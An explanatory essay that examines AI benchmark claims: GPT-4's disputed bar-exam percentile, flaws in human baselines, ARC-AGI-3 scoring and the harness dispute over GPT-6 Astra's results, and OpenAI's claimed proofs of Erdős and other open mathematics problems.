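On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and said it had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297, above the 273 required in Arizona, one of the strictest states.

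The organization that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles, so GPT-4's reported 90th percentile is an estimate. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for it in OpenAI's documents. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned in a footnote that an online chart put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. The best-known such charts come from Illinois, and the estimate matches the February 2019 chart.

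People who take the exam in February are an unusually weak comparison group, because most of them are repeating it after failing in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared the same GPT-4 score with three other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers, Illinois | ~90th percentile | ~95th | ~69th |
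| July test takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. Martínez estimated that 62 percent of first-time test takers scored lower than GPT-4 and that 31 percent scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 candidates, 69 passed, and GPT-4 outscored 31 of those 69, or 45 percent. The paper's abstract gives 48 percent. These are estimates because he had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and infer its width from New York's pass rate.

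He also repeated the multiple-choice section, and GPT-4 answered 75.6 percent of the questions correctly, almost the same as the original 75.7 percent. The essay score is less reliable. The original researchers, who were lawyers but not trained bar examiners, reported no official grading rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with model answers from Maryland whose scores are unknown, and at first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

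Percentiles also depend on how the questions are put to the model, so people can choose a flattering or unflattering figure. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer, and 79.5 percent when given detailed instructions and worked examples. This moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who passed.

The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His criticism of the February group is still convincing, and it doesn't depend on the assumptions behind his other estimates, because the July chart alone lowers GPT-4 to the 68th percentile. The best comparison group depends on the claim. First-time test takers are a sensible group for testing "better than most law graduates", and people who passed are the obvious group for "better than most new lawyers". GPT-4's score supports the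 first claim but falls just short of supporting the second. There is no serious dispute that GPT-4 passed, which was a large improvement on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, which scored around the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers.

Tech Brew (2024) reported Martínez's corrected figures, but *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) still cites the result as near the 90th percentile of human candidates.

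### Exams since 2023

The best models now score too close to the maximum on multiple-choice exams for the results to be of much use in comparing them or measuring how far they are ahead of people. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) gave ten language models four certification exams in privacy and AI governance. The best models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek each scored above 90 percent on all four.

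AI models had not passed every professional exam by 2025. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025) tested models on parts of the exam for European patent attorneys. The best model reached 82 percent accuracy, below the 90 percent the researchers considered necessary for a professional. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result mainly shows that passing one legal exam in 2023 did not imply passing another in 2025.

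Written exams remain more informative. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the highest-scoring human candidates on Indian legal exams, a much tougher comparison group than Martínez's. On every objective exam, where each question has a fixed answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of these top candidates. On three written papers, however, all five graders gave it a lower total than the human answers, by between 9 and 50 points. GPT-4 had also done far worse on the bar exam's essays than on its multiple-choice questions.

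In a newer comparison, one model's result determines whether the models or the students had the higher pass rate. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested eight models and 42 students on three Thai bar exam essays, with a pass mark of 15 out of 30. It reports that 25 percent of the models (two) and 36 percent of the students passed. But it also lists three models with scores above the pass mark: Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 20 each, and GPT-5.4 Pro with 16. Counting all three as passes would raise the models' rate to 37.5 percent, slightly higher than the students'.

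Neither rate is very meaningful, because the eight models do not represent any larger group, and a client seeking legal help from an AI would not pick one at random. The scores of the two best models are more useful. They were one point below the second-best student's, which is strong evidence of skill at Thai bar essays, though three essays are a small test.

Even a perfect score would not show that an AI can do a lawyer's job, since a bar exam doesn't test whether someone can interview a client or recognize when a case is beyond their ability. Martínez also notes that practicing lawyers do not spend their days answering multiple-choice questions, and that the Uniform Bar Examination does not cover the law of any particular state.

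### How human baselines go wrong

The bar exam already had thousands of motivated human candidates to compare AI with. Many AI benchmarks don't, so their makers have to recruit people, and the resulting human baseline can be inaccurate for several reasons.

The simplest problem is testing too few people. Suppose ten people take a test, average 70 percent, and typically differ from that average by 15 points. Another ten people might easily average 62 or 78, so an AI that scores 75 percent has not clearly beaten people in general. Recruiting more people helps with this but not with poor motivation, which was probably a problem in some of the early "superhuman" language results, where the human scores came from badly paid pieceworkers.

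Time and tools can also differ. Candidates for the bar exam have six hours for the 200 multiple-choice questions and may not bring notes. GPT-4 had no notes either, but it had learned from an enormous amount of text, which Martínez compares to taking the exam with the books open. That stored knowledge should count if the claim is that the model gives clients better answers, but if the claim is that it reasons better about law, people should have the books too. Differences can also favor people, such as when they see a diagram that the model receives only as a description.

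*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of AI on a Polish legal exam, points out that contamination by leaked questions is also a concern with exams. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of questions it has never seen, and its training data included 50 of an exam's 200 questions with their answers. It gets those 50 right from memory and 90 of the other 150 by its own ability, for a total of 140, or 70 percent. The score alone does not show that memorization added ten percentage points.

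This can happen without any intention to cheat, since developers collect text from much of the internet, where people post exam questions. Human candidates may practice on old exams, but they would be disqualified for having seen this year's. The best protection is to use questions that were written after the model's training ended or that the examiners have kept secret. If a model does much better on old questions than on equally difficult new ones, memory is the likely reason.

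Finally, reports may present average people as experts. In the bar exam story, "nine out of ten test takers" sounded like nine out of ten lawyers, but many people in the February group had failed the exam at least once. It also matters who took the tests in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games with its own human baseline.

Readers could spot most of these faults if developers described their baselines properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard. Each report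 contained several of the recommended details about its tests, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

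## GPT-6 Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 test

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark so that prior reading, which can prepare a language model for a law exam, would help as little as possible. The player gets an unfamiliar computer game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 percent (a figure revised in April). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived.

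### The games and their predecessors

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and it has to learn what each action does by trying it. In tu93, one of the games in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols, but no on-screen text explains this.

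*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, restricts the games to ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as that objects persist and collide, or that some things on the screen pursue goals. Designers may not use letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 harder ones secret. It uses 55 of the secret games, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models.

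The two earlier versions of the test used puzzles instead of games. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, but the winning program in a 2020 contest solved only about 20 percent. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes each, and the winners of that year's contest scored 24 percent. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the second.

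The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and learn from the correct ones, millions of times. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colors, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation therefore designed the secret games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones.

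*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A very low AI score at release is therefore partly a result of the test's design. It shows that AI does badly at something, but doesn't measure how far AI trails people in general.

### How the scoring works

The score compares how many actions the AI needs with how many people needed. Only moves in the game count, and a model may think for as long as it likes between them. For each level it completes:

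Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The foundation caps the ratio at 1.15 so one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Squaring the ratio penalizes inefficiency, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent for the level instead of 50. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the total score is the average of all game scores.

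Here is an invented example:

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The game score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 27 percent, even though the AI completed four of the five levels. A total score of 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 30 percent of the games.

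To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper describes the effect as negligible, because a level completed that slowly would score less than 4 percent. But a model stopped on level 2 also can't attempt the later levels, which count for more.

### What "100 percent solvable" means

The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public who played the games at a testing center in San Francisco. They received $115–140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they solved. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and the organizers asked them to finish after about 20 minutes.

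The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which is true in the sense that at least two of the ten testers completed every level of each game. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The human action count for each level is the median among testers who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. To score 100 percent, a person would have to complete every game about as efficiently as the typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but this estimate is plausible because unfinished levels count as zero.

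The human baseline was originally stricter. In a forum thread that lairv opened on *ARC-AGI-3*, a critic quoted the launch definition, which set the baseline at the second-best first attempt by number of actions, and objected that this did not measure an average person. By April, the paper was using the median. The critic also complained that the "regular people" had signed up to solve puzzles. The foundation did not select them for ability, but people who volunteer may well like puzzles more than most.

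### From 0.5 to 100 percent in eight months

Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both below the best model's score when the test was released. Scores rose sharply in July.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on secret games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
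| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

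According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation tested Opus 5 at only one setting because time was short, so the model might have scored higher at another. The November results probably come from the Provider Adapter, because the same list gives GPT-6 99.95 percent, which matches its Provider Adapter run. They therefore shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent.

Three companies now have models that score near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, but many other recent models do badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Solving the older puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee much skill at exploring an unfamiliar game, and whether "AI" can do this depends on which model is meant.

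### What the two harnesses supply

Astra's two scores resulted from a dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8 percent, and traced much of the problem to the harness. Models like Sol write private reasoning before each answer, but the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest part.

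OpenAI repeated the test on the public games with two settings from its own products. One preserves the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarizes old material when the conversation gets too long. Sol scored 38.3 percent, up from 13.3 percent, and wrote a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use a common harness when ranking models, but it doesn't make the harness a good measure of how well each model can learn, since a person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also play badly.

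By September the foundation was reporting results from both. ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company, in which a model keeps whatever notes it chooses to write for itself during a game. The Provider Adapter adds the company's own memory features, which for Astra are the two settings from July. The foundation ran Astra in each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts (costs are to the nearest thousand dollars):

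| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

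With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The runs were also cheaper, presumably because Astra didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly. In cases it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished in less than a third of the time.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. But the headline goes too far, because the model had clearly improved a great deal, and the harness determined how much of that improvement showed in the score. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory settings in July and reached only 38.3 percent, on the easier public games. In the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol.

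TNW rightly criticizes many press reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent even though the two models were tested with different harnesses. Part of the gain that these reports credited to the new model came from the harness.

The 62.7 percent score is the right one for comparing Astra with another company's model under equal conditions. The 99.9 percent score is better for predicting how well Astra can perform for a customer. It is also better for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers remembered their earlier thinking.

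Neither harness includes instructions on how to play, but others do. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without help and 97.1 percent in a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. The foundation attributes this to such harnesses containing human strategies that suit some games and not others. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers and benchmark creators warn that Astra's records depend on "heavy prompt optimization". That criticism would fit the Duke harness, but it poorly describes a harness that lets a model remember its own reasoning.

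### How Astra compares with the human testers

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels and averaged 51.7 percent fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected an AI able to solve the games to still need more exploration than people, and acknowledges that this prediction was wrong for the best models.

In the recordings, Astra wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand that it had made up for each game, which may help explain how it managed this. In a game with colored parts that change length, for example, it noted which part to extend or shorten and in what order. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote small programs for tu93 that planned routes through the maze, handled combat and predicted the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, or even a notepad, so the foundation treats that test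 separately.

These results are strong evidence of Astra's narrow superiority over ordinary adults playing a short game for the first time. They don't show how it would do against keen puzzle players. They also don't show that it thinks faster than people, since the score ignores the time between moves. Astra was also more expensive than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

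It is harder to say how unfamiliar the games were. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar games even if the test games are kept secret. The human testers weren't complete beginners either, because most adults have played some kind of video game. They also tried about nine games per session and could improve as they went.

### Whether it amounts to general intelligence

OpenAI's launch page presents ARC-AGI-3 as a test that Astra has maxed out, which is accurate for the Provider Adapter but not for the Standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, who described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The words "on the benchmark" limit the claim considerably. The Japanese version mistranslates Kamradt's "our human action-efficiency baseline" as a baseline set by OpenAI, which makes an outside organization's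 measurement look like the company's own.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further. According to Live Science, he said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that it "might be about this model". He was guessing how people would later see it, and the magazine's headline about an "AGI era" is considerably firmer. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote without hedging that "AGI has arrived", but he also mentioned 400,000 processors that were about to come online, and his company sells them. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* says that OpenAI itself never called Astra AGI, which is only narrowly true given how close Brockman came.

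ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life, and it says it made clear at launch that a top score wouldn't be proof. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and no single set of games could establish that. Withholding the label while planning harder tests is consistent with this definition, though it could look like moving the goalposts. A series of such tests can show that an AI still lacks some human ability, and the case for AGI gets stronger as it gets harder to design a test that people pass and AI fails.

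Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks set a lower bar in a comment in Nature in early 2026, months before Astra, arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. Part of their argument is that no individual is good at everything, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. This is reasonable for specialized knowledge but less convincing for learning a simple game, which most people can do at least partly. The best models scored 0.50 percent on this in March. The harness caused some of that failure, but Sol's results with better memory suggest that much of it was real. Astra's results have since removed this objection, so the argument is stronger now than when it was published.

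*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divides intelligence into ten abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. The separate scores are more informative than the total, since a system could score 90 percent without being able to remember anything from one week to the next, and most employers would find it less useful than that total suggests.

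The ARC-AGI-3 games Astra played mainly test one of the ten abilities, reasoning about new problems. They don't test hearing, and they test vision very little because the model receives each frame as text. They also don't test long-term memory, because the notes a model keeps in the Standard harness last only for one game. A model could therefore score high on ARC-AGI-3 and still have large gaps in its other abilities.

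Entrepreneur cites two other objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, calls the systems "jagged AGI" because their abilities are so uneven. Manolo Remiddi would reserve the term AGI for AI whose output people can trust without checking. That standard is too strict, since hospitals and newspapers routinely check the work of intelligent people. Mollick's description fits the evidence better, but it leaves open how unreliable a system can be, and at which tasks, and still count as "general".

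## The Erdős problems and OpenAI's mass release of proofs

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics. In May 2026 the company correctly announced that a newer model had refuted a famous conjecture. Five months later it published claimed results on hundreds of open problems in one day.

Both of the earlier announcements concerned questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogs these questions on a website, which in September 2026 listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Some of the problems are central to branches of mathematics, while others have attracted little attention and turn out to need only modest effort.

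### The false claim of October 2025

The claim grew as people passed it on. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. The Decoder explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

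Finding a forgotten proof among decades of papers is useful, but Weil had announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems. Some commentators then made the opposite mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". The episode showed that OpenAI's staff had not checked a claim before posting it, but not whether GPT-5 or its successors could solve a problem that really was open.

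By January 2026 AI systems had solved several Erdős problems that did seem to be new, and the dispute shifted to how much this mattered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, asked whether the Erdős problems were mathematically significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. Some of the proofs also had nobody to vouch for them. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, later noted that several people who submitted AI-generated proofs online admitted they weren't qualified to check them.

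### The unit distance conjecture

The May 2026 result was much harder to dismiss. It concerns a question Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface.

Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*, since each point has four neighbors and each pair involves two points. A finer grid gives more pairs. If neighboring points are one fifth of a unit apart, a point has partners five steps across or up, and also three across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 partners, and a large grid has nearly 6*n* pairs. Still finer grids allow more partners per point, but the number of partners grows very slowly.

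Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. He expected the largest possible number of pairs to be *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* increases. OpenAI's model found a family of ever larger arrangements for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, states that for some fixed ε greater than 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) unit distances.

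According to *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that ε can be 0.014. For a million points, *n*^1.014 is about 1.2 million, fewer pairs than a plain grid has. The new arrangements are guaranteed to have more pairs than a grid only when *n* is astronomically large, but that is enough to refute the conjecture because it covers all values of *n*.

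Campfyre's *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture* reports that the model used techniques from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. The paper lists OpenAI as its only author. Outside mathematicians Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman also verified the proof. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) points out that Bloom, who had exposed the false claim in October, wrote remarks in support of the new claim.

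The model was unlikely to have just found an old paper again, because the problem was famous and mathematicians had believed the opposite of what the model proved for nearly 80 years. OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 book that calls it possibly the best-known problem in its field. On this one problem, the model did better than the whole field. Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto as saying it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself".

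### Counting the failures

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the unit distance result an "existence proof", meaning that it shows AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but not how often it does so.

At the start of August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. It claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, noticed that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The same ten results could have come from trying 12 problems, which would mean the model succeeds five times out of six and a solution costs about $2,400, or from trying 1,000, which would mean it succeeds once in a hundred attempts and a solution costs about $200,000.

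A month later Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, released a test that records failures as well as successes (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures, drawn from 65 problems, that he considered significant and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could use mathematical software and an offline collection of papers. An attempt succeeded only if it produced a proof or disproof in Lean that an automatic checker accepted.

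A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. No mathematician had solved any of the problems when Bloom chose them, so 3 percent is a better result than it would be on an ordinary exam.

The Lean requirement probably lowers the scores. The unit distance proof takes up 18 pages in English, but the later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the English version could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom say in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the test, that earlier demonstrations by AI companies fall short of a systematic study. The test is more systematic, but it covers only hard problems that interested Erdős, a small part of mathematics.

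Epoch AI also made extra attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups. Counting these, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

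The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. A company that published only the successful runs could truthfully report that each solution cost less than $1,400.

Models do much better on problems that a person has already solved. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, an independent project in which mathematicians contribute ten research problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online. Expert referees accepted a solution to seven of the ten from at least one of four AI systems. This in effect compares the models with one specialist per problem. The gap between seven in ten and two in 68 suggests that surpassing a whole field is much harder, though First Proof also did not require translation into Lean.

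Epoch AI's results page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release earlier that month.

### What OpenAI released in October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI posted a collection of manuscripts by an unreleased model to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. News reports gave different totals, partly because they counted different things.

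| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Families of related results published | 372 |
| Manuscripts on 6 October | 722 |
| Manuscripts after three withdrawals | 719 |
| Share of main results with a Lean proof | about 42% |

The newsletter Understanding AI gives another figure, 706 "significant results", without explaining it. Withdrawals don't account for the difference, so it probably comes from counting the same collection by a different rule. Neither 706 nor 722 is the number of problems solved, because a family can include several proofs of the same result as well as its consequences. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent.

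The claimed results on well-known problems include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote of a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

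This time OpenAI said how many problems it had tried. The 372 published families are about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems, and the full solutions are about 6 percent. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45 percent. The model may have solved more, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published only results it considered significant enough. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Unlike a success rate, that list would show which kinds of mathematics the model still can't do.

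OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people contributed little beyond the problem itself. Outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's claim, because the company published prompts for only ten of the results. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

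The model may also have posed some of the problems itself. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspected this because some questions were very specialized or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer a magazine's question about it. If the mathematicians are right, some of the "open problems" were questions that nobody had tried to answer, which makes solving them less impressive. But the model would also have shown some skill at asking questions, which matters at least as much in research as answering them.

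The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model tried almost 11 problems for every family in the release, so if failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, each family required about 32 hours' worth. These hours measure computing, not elapsed time.

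### What the checkers found

The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level. These figures don't give an error rate because they include only mistakes in papers that someone had already read closely.

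Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the release's Lean proofs matched the original problems. A team at the University of Cambridge had just found a similar mismatch, between the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the accompanying paper. Sutherland is more worried about the results without Lean proofs, which make up more than half of the total. He expects most of the release to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) strongly criticizes the way companies publish such proofs but accepts that many of the results are correct.

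Correct proofs may still contain few new ideas. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the families, sorting techniques into new ones, established ones, and new combinations of established ones. Xie calls these judgments of novelty provisional and sometimes mixed, and didn't run any of the Lean proofs.

Some of the evidence in the press was weaker than it looked. Engadget reported that OpenAI's advisory group on mathematics had "confirmed" the breakthroughs, but according to International Business Times the group hadn't endorsed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and getting the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". But Sol is an older model that had solved none of Bloom's 68 problems, so its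 rejection of a much stronger model's proof is very weak evidence against it. It is more telling that, as Lee also reports, a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible.

### The complaint about unpaid refereeing

Mathematicians referee each other's papers for free, and in return they expect authors to try to be correct and clear. Many felt that OpenAI had broken this understanding by leaving them hundreds of papers that nobody at the company had properly checked. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less harsh and said that the citations of other people's work were better in the papers he looked at. The Association for Human Mathematics described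 the release as a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

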